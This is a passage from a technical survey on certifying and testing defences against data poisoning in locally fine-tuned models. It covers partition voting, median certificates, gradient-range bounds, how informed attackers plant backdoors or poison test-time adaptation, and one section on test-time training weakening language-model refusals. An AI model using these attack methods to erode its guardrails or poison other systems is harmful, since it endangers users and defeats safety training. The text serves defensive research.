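This certificate does not depend on how each model learns. Hammoudeh and Lowd's version for regression requires only that a model always give the same prediction for the same part of the data and the same query. A local learner meets this requirement if the defender fixes its random choices. The defender can train a separate global model on each part, fine-tune it on the query's neighbours from that part, and count its prediction as one vote. A false record belongs to only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote, even if it affects that part's encoder, choice of *k* or starting weights.

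A defender can therefore certify local fine-tuning of a deep network without any assumption about convexity or step size. The parts must not share anything learned from the poisoned data, such as an encoder trained on the full set, but they can share an encoder trained on clean outside data.

The guarantee is stronger if the defender splits the training set before retrieving neighbours. Suppose the defender instead retrieves 500 neighbours from the whole set and then divides them among 51 models. A false record that enters the neighbourhood joins one part and pushes a genuine record out of another, so it can corrupt two votes. The 40-to-11 vote then withstands only seven insertions instead of 14. Splitting first and retrieving about ten neighbours from each part finds roughly the same records and keeps the full guarantee.

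This approach requires much more computation and leaves less data for each model. With 250 fine-tuning steps in each of 51 parts, one query takes 12,750 steps. If the training set has 10,000 records, each part has only about 196, so 50 neighbours would be about a quarter of the part. Ten neighbours would be closer to the query but may be too few for a network to learn from.

For simpler local methods, splitting the data can also weaken the certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared one large nearest-neighbour vote with many small ones on separate parts of the data. If the large vote withstands *R* changes, each of *T* small votes withstands about *R*/*T*. An attacker needs to corrupt only about half of the small votes, so the combination withstands about *R*/2. Splitting would probably also weaken the stability bound for retrained linear models, because that bound depends on the ratio of *e*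 to *k* as well. Splitting makes most sense for deep networks, which have no useful certificate of their own.

A single neighbourhood also does better in experiments when simple voting is accurate enough. Jia and colleagues tuned several methods to have similar accuracy without an attack, then allowed 1,000 arbitrary changes on MNIST. Voting within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 40.8% higher than DPA and 22.9% higher than bagging, which trains its models on random samples of the data. An alteration can corrupt two of DPA's votes, so the gap with DPA might be smaller against an attacker who only inserts records.

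*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by letting the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the gain as slight. A large gain may not be possible. According to the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if accurate prediction requires *m* clean records, a training set of *n* records can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *n*/*m*. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. For example, with 10,000 records and a learner that needs 50, *n*/*m* is 200, so DPA could train 200 models, and a unanimous prediction would withstand 99 insertions.

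*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the approach to language models, certifying their calls to external tools when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the training data. Training separate models on parts of the data and combining them by vote also reduced the measured success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Each model was trained in the ordinary way on its part, without retrieval, so the results support the voting step but not the step of training on similar records.

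### Certifying a predicted number

Many models, including recommenders, predict numbers such as ratings, prices or temperatures. Votes for exact numbers rarely agree, and a single false record can move an average as far as the attacker likes. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the median instead of the average. To certify that a prediction stays at or below a limit, they count the votes on each side of it, which turns the problem into a vote between two classes.

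Suppose five neighbours vote 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the prediction is their median, 4. If the upper limit is 5.4, four votes are below it, and the median stays below it as long as at least three are, so the prediction withstands one replaced vote. In general, with an odd number of votes *T*, of which *s* are on the safe side of the limit, the prediction withstands *s* − ⌈*T*/2⌉ replacements. To certify a range, the defender does this calculation for both ends and takes the smaller result. The votes can come from neighbours or from models trained on separate parts of the training data.

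A part may also withstand more than one false record before its vote crosses the limit. In the same example, suppose the attacker needs three changes to corrupt the first vote, four for the second, and so on up to seven for the last. To move the median past 5.4, the attacker must corrupt two of the four safe votes, and the easiest two take seven changes in total. The prediction therefore withstands six changes instead of one.

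Finding out how many changes each model withstands is the hard part. Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain the model with each record left out in turn. If the prediction stays on the safe side of the threshold every time, corrupting it takes at least two deletions. This guarantee covers only deletions, but it is enough against an attacker who only inserts records, because deleting the inserted records from the poisoned set gives the clean set.

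They tested the methods on six datasets. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, a prediction counted as safe if it was guaranteed to stay within 15% of the true price. The best ensemble certified half of the predictions against corruption of 1% of the roughly 2,600 training records, or about 26 houses, though for more than one change per model its analysis covers only deletions. A median over nearest neighbours certified fewer predictions but withstood more corruption, still certifying 30% of them when 4% of the records, or about 104 houses, were corrupted.

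The same pattern appeared on the other datasets. With little poison, the ensembles' certified accuracy was higher by as much as 3.5 times, but nearest neighbours had the largest certified limits. On a weather dataset, their highest limit was five times that of the best ensemble. A defender who expects few false records should probably train models, while one who expects many may have to use the neighbours' labels or values directly.

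### Following every possible training run

The previous methods either limit how the model learns or train many models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) certifies a single network by calculating a range for each weight that contains every value it could reach under any allowed poisoning. At each training step, the method finds the smallest and largest possible gradient and widens the ranges accordingly. After training, it checks whether any combination of weights within the ranges could change the prediction.

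To allow for arbitrary false records, the defender has to clip each component of a record's gradient to between −κ and κ. For example, if κ = 1, all 50 records in a batch have a gradient of 0.4 for one weight, and the attacker can replace five of them, the average gradient lies between (45 × 0.4 − 5)/50 = 0.26 and (45 × 0.4 + 5)/50 = 0.46. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by between 0.026 and 0.046. The calculation for each later step must allow for the resulting range of weights as well as for five more false gradients.

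The proof assumes that the starting weights, the settings and the order of the records are the same with and without poison. Retrieval can break the last assumption, because a false record that becomes the nearest neighbour moves all the others down one place and so changes the order of training. Training on all *k* neighbours as one batch avoids this.

A poisoned starting point is harder to handle. Sosnin and colleagues allow for a set of possible starting weights in their general formulation, but the simple version of their method can't show that training brings those weights together. If the loss has curvature *h*, a real training step of size *s* shrinks the gap between two runs by a factor of 1 − *sh*. The method calculates the range of possible weights by combining the smallest weight with the largest gradient, although no single run has both, so the range grows by a factor of 1 + *sh*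 at each step. With *sh* = 0.01, 500 steps make the range about 145 times wider, even for a convex loss where the true gap almost disappears. For local fine-tuning, the simple version is useful mainly when the starting model is known to be clean.

More exact calculations avoid much of this growth but take far longer. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points, one of which could have a flipped label. The simple ranges took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 340. An exact optimisation reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. A neighbourhood of 50 or 500 records is similarly small, so a defender might have to choose between a certificate too loose to use and one that takes too long to compute.

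The method is more useful with large batches. For label flips on MNIST, it computed certificates in a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a version of DPA with 3,000 models. But DPA gave stronger guarantees in every case tested. In a test closer to local fine-tuning, Sosnin and colleagues took a network trained on some types of retinal scan and fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch came from a new type that an attacker might have mislabelled. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in a batch could have wrong labels.

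That result came from a clean starting model and far more data than a neighbourhood would contain. The method's speed is still encouraging, because the simple version usually adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training, while partition voting needs a separate training run for every part.

### Assumptions and guarantees

In every row of the table, the attacker can poison at most *e* records. Except where noted in the row, the encoder, the distance and *k* must not depend on the poisoned data.

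| Method | Further assumptions | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among *k* neighbours | Fixed rules for breaking ties | The label cannot change if *e* ≤ ⌈(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)/2⌉ − 1 |
| Vote among *k* neighbours, with *k* tuned on the poisoned data | The attacker only inserts records | The label is the same as without the inserted records, for predictions that pass the check |
| Local retraining | Convex loss, gradients of length at most *L*, penalty *r*, training to the exact minimum | The weights move by at most 2*Le*/(*rk*) |
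| Local fine-tuning | As for retraining, but with *T* full-batch steps of size *s* ≤ 2/(*r* + *M*) and a start displaced by at most *D* | The weights move by at most (1 − *sr*)ᵀ*D* + 2*Le*/(*rk*) |
| Vote over disjoint parts, with any local learner in each | Repeatable training and nothing learned from poisoned data shared between parts; the encoder and *k* may depend on a part's own data | The label cannot change if *e* insertions or deletions corrupt too few votes to reverse the majority |
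| Median of *T* neighbours or models, *T* odd | As for the corresponding vote | The number stays below a chosen limit if *e* is at most the number of votes below it minus ⌈*T*/2⌉ |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Fixed record order and settings, a known range of starting weights, clipped gradients if false records can be arbitrary | The final weights stay within calculated ranges, and the label cannot change if all weights in those ranges agree on it |

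## Testing the defence against an informed attacker

A certificate covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, but most deep networks fine-tuned on a neighbourhood have no useful certificate. The defender therefore has to rely on tests, which cover only the attacks that someone has tried. A good test rules out explanations other than the defence for a failed attack, such as that the attack was weak from the start or that any extra training would have stopped it.

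### Four predictions for each target

An experimenter plants poison in a copy of the training set, trains the global model on it, and predicts each target's label in four ways:

1. with the global model as it is;
2. after fine-tuning it on 50 random training records;
3. after fine-tuning it on the target's 50 nearest neighbours;
4. after fine-tuning it on the 50 nearest records that are not poisoned, which only someone who planted the poison can pick out.

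Every fine-tuned model starts from the same weights and takes the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Fine-tuning on random records shows the effect of extra training alone. If fine-tuning on the target's neighbours lowers attack success further, their similarity to the target explains the difference. Fine-tuning on the neighbours with the poison removed shows how much harm the retrieved poison does. RVD's evaluation compared only the unchanged model with the one fine-tuned on neighbours, so it can't show whether similarity mattered.

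The attack success rates in the next table are invented, to show how different faults would appear.

| Situation | No update | Random records | Neighbours | Neighbours without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence works | 80% | 75% | 12% | 10% |
| The search retrieves poison | 80% | 75% | 95% | 10% |
| Local training misses the poison | 80% | 75% | 73% | 72% |
| Any extra training works | 80% | 14% | 12% | 11% |

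If clean neighbours don't help, the experimenter can train for more steps to see whether the training was too short. Repeating the test with an encoder trained on clean data would show whether a poisoned encoder had retrieved the wrong neighbours. If neither change helps, the poison probably affects weights that training on the neighbours barely changes. If extra training on any records works, the defender can fine-tune the global model once on random records instead of training for every query.

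The same design works for local retraining if the experimenter trains a fresh model on each set of records. In both cases, the experimenter should repeat the experiment on a training set without poison, to measure any gain in accuracy unrelated to the attack.

Before seeing the attacks, the defender should set *k*, the learning rate and the number of steps, and decide what would count as failure. For example, the defence might count as a failure if more than 10% of attacks succeed, or if accuracy for any group of users falls by more than two percentage points.

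### What to measure

The attack success rate should exclude targets that the model would get wrong anyway. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label because a clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. Counting them would have given the attacker a success rate of almost 13% without any poison.

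The experimenter should also count how often the defence restores the true label, since it may replace the attacker's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. Accuracy on clean inputs matters too, because a model ruined by fine-tuning may never give the attacker's label, and the low attack success rate will then make the defence look excellent.

Average accuracy can hide serious harm to rare groups. If a group makes up 2% of queries and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. Local training could easily cause this, because a group with only 30 training records cannot fill a neighbourhood of 50, and the 20 neighbours from other groups may pull the prediction towards the majority. The experimenter therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for each group, with enough test inputs from the small ones.

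Time per query should include the search and the reset as well as the training. The slowest queries matter as much as the average if users are waiting for an answer.

### What an informed attacker could aim at

An informed attacker knows the encoder, *k*, the learning rate and the number of steps, and chooses the poison after the defender has fixed them. The attacker can target at least four weaknesses.

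The attacker's most obvious target is the neighbourhood, the set of similar training records used to train the local model. Counting the false records in each neighbourhood would show whether a failed attack had placed any there. If the defender also checks whether neighbouring labels agree, the attacker has to get past that check too, and having to do so weakened some of the attacks in *TraceGuard*.

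An attacker can also poison the encoder, which may then retrieve clean records of the wrong class. Removing known poison from the neighbourhood doesn't help in that case, so only a comparison with a clean encoder will reveal the problem.

The attacker could also plant behaviour that local training leaves unchanged, such as a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the neighbouring records. The test therefore has to include inputs with the trigger.

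Finally, an attacker with a large query budget may send so many queries that the service takes fewer training steps for each or returns the global model's answer instead. The experimenter should measure attack success under whichever fallback the service uses during heavy load, because the service may handle the attacker's target that way.

### Why attacks that ignore the defence are weak evidence

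The attacks in RVD's evaluation all predate it, so none was designed to defeat it. Research on test-time adaptation, where attackers submit poisoned test inputs, suggests how much that can matter.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tried to disrupt TENT, a method that adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident. They used poisoned images that the model confidently assigned to a wrong class. When they designed these images on the original model, TENT misclassified 19% of other users' images, about the same as without an attack, so it appeared to resist the poisoning. When they instead designed the images on a copy that followed the model's updates, and kept the images' internal features close to those of ordinary images, the error rose to 54%.

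Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, tested their attack against a defence that averages a model's weights over time. The defence cut the attack's success rate from around 80–95% to about 13%, but blurring, cropping and flipping the poisoned images raised it to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen had not optimised the attack against weight averaging, so an informed attacker may be able to exceed 41%.

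An informed attack can also fail for technical reasons unrelated to security. Most attacks use gradients to work out how to alter each record. Nguyen and Nguyen tested a defence that replaces an average with a median, which gives an attacker little gradient information because small changes to most values don't move the median. They designed the attack on the original model instead, and it still succeeded against the defence about 80% of the time.

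Nearest-neighbour search probably creates the same false impression of safety. A tiny change to a record usually doesn't change the list of neighbours, so the gradient through the search is zero. An attack that relies on this gradient may fail even when a copy of the target with a false label would succeed. The experimenter should include attacks that don't use gradients and attacks that replace the search with a smooth approximation.

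### Some inputs are much easier to attack

Test results also depend on which targets the experimenter picks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues took 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching to try to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times, with poison making up 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

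They predicted the difficulty of an attack from how consistently a clean model classifies the target during training. For *M* training runs of *N* passes each, their score is

EPA = (1/*MN*) ΣΣ **1**[*f*ₘₙ(*x*) = *y*],

where *f*ₘₙ is the model after pass *n* of run *m*, and **1** equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. EPA stands for "ergodic prediction accuracy", and is just the share of these predictions that are correct. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 passes, so each score summarises 4,000 predictions.

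Among aeroplane images, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 with the highest scores and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. The model's final confidence was a poor substitute for these scores in predicting attack success. In one comparison, the model's average confidence was at least 99.8% in both groups of images, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other.

The difference remained even with more poison. Raising the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set increased attack success only from 64% to 73% for ten high-scoring images. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set was enough to reach 70% success for ten low-scoring images.

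EPA separates the easiest and hardest targets better than it ranks ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. It did not work reliably on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, attacks succeeded on 66% of high-scoring images and 25% of low-scoring ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. The study excluded backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

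The label the attacker wants also matters. Attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time for the hardest wrong class and 93% for the easiest. To predict this, the study uses the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give the wrong label:

δ = min{η > 0 : *f*(*x*; *w* − η*g*) = *y*ₚ},

where *w* is the clean model's weights, *y*ₚ the wrong label and *g* the gradient of the loss for that label. A larger δ should mean a harder attack. This was usually right for the hardest and easiest classes, but not for horses, where the easier class had the larger distance.

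Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. The easiest targets are more important for judging a defence, because an attacker who can choose will prefer them. If the experimenter tests only hard targets, the defence may get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. A useful test would include easy, hard and randomly chosen targets, with separate results for each group and several wrong labels tried for each target.

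Targets that are easy to attack might also be particularly hard for a local defence to protect. If a clean model often misclassifies an image during training, the image's neighbours may come from several classes, and fine-tuning on them may not help much. Nobody seems to have checked this.

### How many attacks are enough

Suppose an experimenter runs 50 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

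*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

The attack's true success rate could be about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 targets would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more takes 299 attacks without a success.

Only attacks that work on the undefended model provide much evidence about the defence. In the gradient-matching tests of Pawelczyk and colleagues, about 30% of attacks worked without a defence. At that rate, only 15 of 50 attacks would test the defence, and even if all 15 failed against it, that would be consistent with a true success rate of 18%. Repeating an attack eight times on the same target doesn't solve this problem, because results for the same target tend to be similar.

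These tests can take a lot of computation. Gradient-matching experiments on CIFAR-10 took Xu, Zhang and colleagues up to 1 hour 40 minutes each, so 299 of them could occupy one graphics processor for three weeks. When they trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network, each attack took about a minute. An experimenter could use the faster setting to find the defence's weaknesses and the slower one to confirm them.

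Running more trials cannot make up for a weak attack. The 6% limit applies only to the same kind of attack on targets chosen in the same way. A better attack could succeed much more often.

### Poisoning through test inputs

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* describes an early attack on a model that trained on each arriving image by predicting how far the image had been rotated, and kept the weight changes for the next image. Ten poisoned images reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to 42%. The paper does not test an attack on the version that resets its weights after every image.

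*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that one user's images can also affect the results for other users' images in the same batch. Many image networks normalise each internal feature by subtracting its average over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has the values 3, 1, 1 and 1 for four images, and the first image is the target. The average is 1.5, so subtracting it leaves the target with 1.5. If an attacker changes one of the other images so that its value is 15, the average rises to 5 and the subtraction leaves the target with −2, even though the target image is unchanged.

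In experiments, an attacker who controlled 10 of the 200 images in a batch could make the model give a chosen image a specific wrong label at least 92.8% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of small images, 10 malicious images succeeded only about 25% of the time, and 40 succeeded at least 83% of the time. The attacks were usually most successful against a method that recalculated the averages without training any weights, so resetting trained weights between batches would not have prevented them.

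These attackers knew the model's current weights and could see other users' images. Su and colleagues tested more realistic attackers, who knew only the original weights, saw only their own images and had to submit the poison while the service was running. The table shows the error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images. "Earlier attack" is the method of Wu and colleagues, adapted to these limits, and "new attack" is one of two that Su and colleagues designed.

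| Adaptation method | No attack | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Average of seven methods | 18.3% | 20.1% | 36.3% |

They concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. That seems right for CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time, but not for TENT. Without the new attack, TENT brought the model's error well below the 43.8% it had with no adaptation, but the attack raised the error well above that level.

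The 2026 attack by Nguyen and Nguyen makes this result less reassuring. It makes the model give a chosen label to images with a trigger, while predictions for other images look normal. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, and cannot see other users' images. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 79–96% of the time against five adaptation methods. Two older attacks that were not designed for this goal succeeded 5–9% of the time, compared with about 3% without any attack. The new attack partly overcame CoTTA's weight averaging. However, the attacker's images must be in the same batch as the target, which may be hard to arrange on a busy service.

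### Safety guardrails in language models

Test-time training can also undo the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested this with 50 harmful requests. They generated ten answers to each request, reset the weights after every request, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was harmful.

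In the mildest test, the model trained only on the text of the request before answering it. The average success rate rose from 4% to 17%. Larger models changed little. Llama3 70B went from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B stayed at or below 2%. The effect also depended on the number of training steps. For Gemma 7B, the rate was 10% without training, 18% after one step, and 6–8% after two or more. These rates are based on 50 requests, so the difference between 10% and 18% is four requests, and the results for individual models are fairly uncertain.

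When the attacker could also supply a few training examples, the average rose to 95%. Antonelli and colleagues place Hardt and Sun's method in this category because an attacker might control some of the text it retrieves. In their experiments the attacker supplied all the examples, but a neighbourhood may also contain many genuine records. Nobody seems to have measured how much those genuine records would protect the model.

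Scoring the answers was difficult because training on so little text sometimes made the model produce nonsense. In one check, an automated judge classified all 50 nonsensical answers as harmful. Without a separate test of whether an answer made sense, standard judges overstated attack success by up to 13 percentage points. Anyone testing local fine-tuning on a language model should read some of the answers.

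Antonelli and colleagues also propose checking the updated model before it answers. Their detector measures whether training has made a private set of harmful answers more likely. On four models, it flagged every harmful training request in the test and at most 2% of harmless ones. They expect that an attacker who knows or guesses the private set could evade it. A defender could run the same check after local fine-tuning, but each query would require more computation.

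### What resetting and stored records prevent

Local fine-tuning avoids some of these risks if it trains only on stored records, which keeps the query itself out of training, and resets the weights after each query, which keeps one query's updates from affecting the next.

| Risk | Resetting after each query | Training only on stored records |
|---|---|---|
| One query changes predictions for later users | Prevents it, if the reset includes the optimiser and normalisation averages | Does not prevent it alone, because repeated queries can retrieve the same false records |
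| Queries in one batch affect each other | Does not prevent it | Prevents it only if normalisation does not use other users' queries |
| Training on a harmful request weakens guardrails | Does not prevent it | Prevents training on the request, but training on retrieved records may still weaken them |
| False records already in the training set | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |

A service that processes several queries together should therefore use fixed normalisation averages or handle each query separately. It also needs to control what enters the store, because if it adds users' inputs to its training records, as a recommender does with new ratings, later searches can retrieve a poisoned input.
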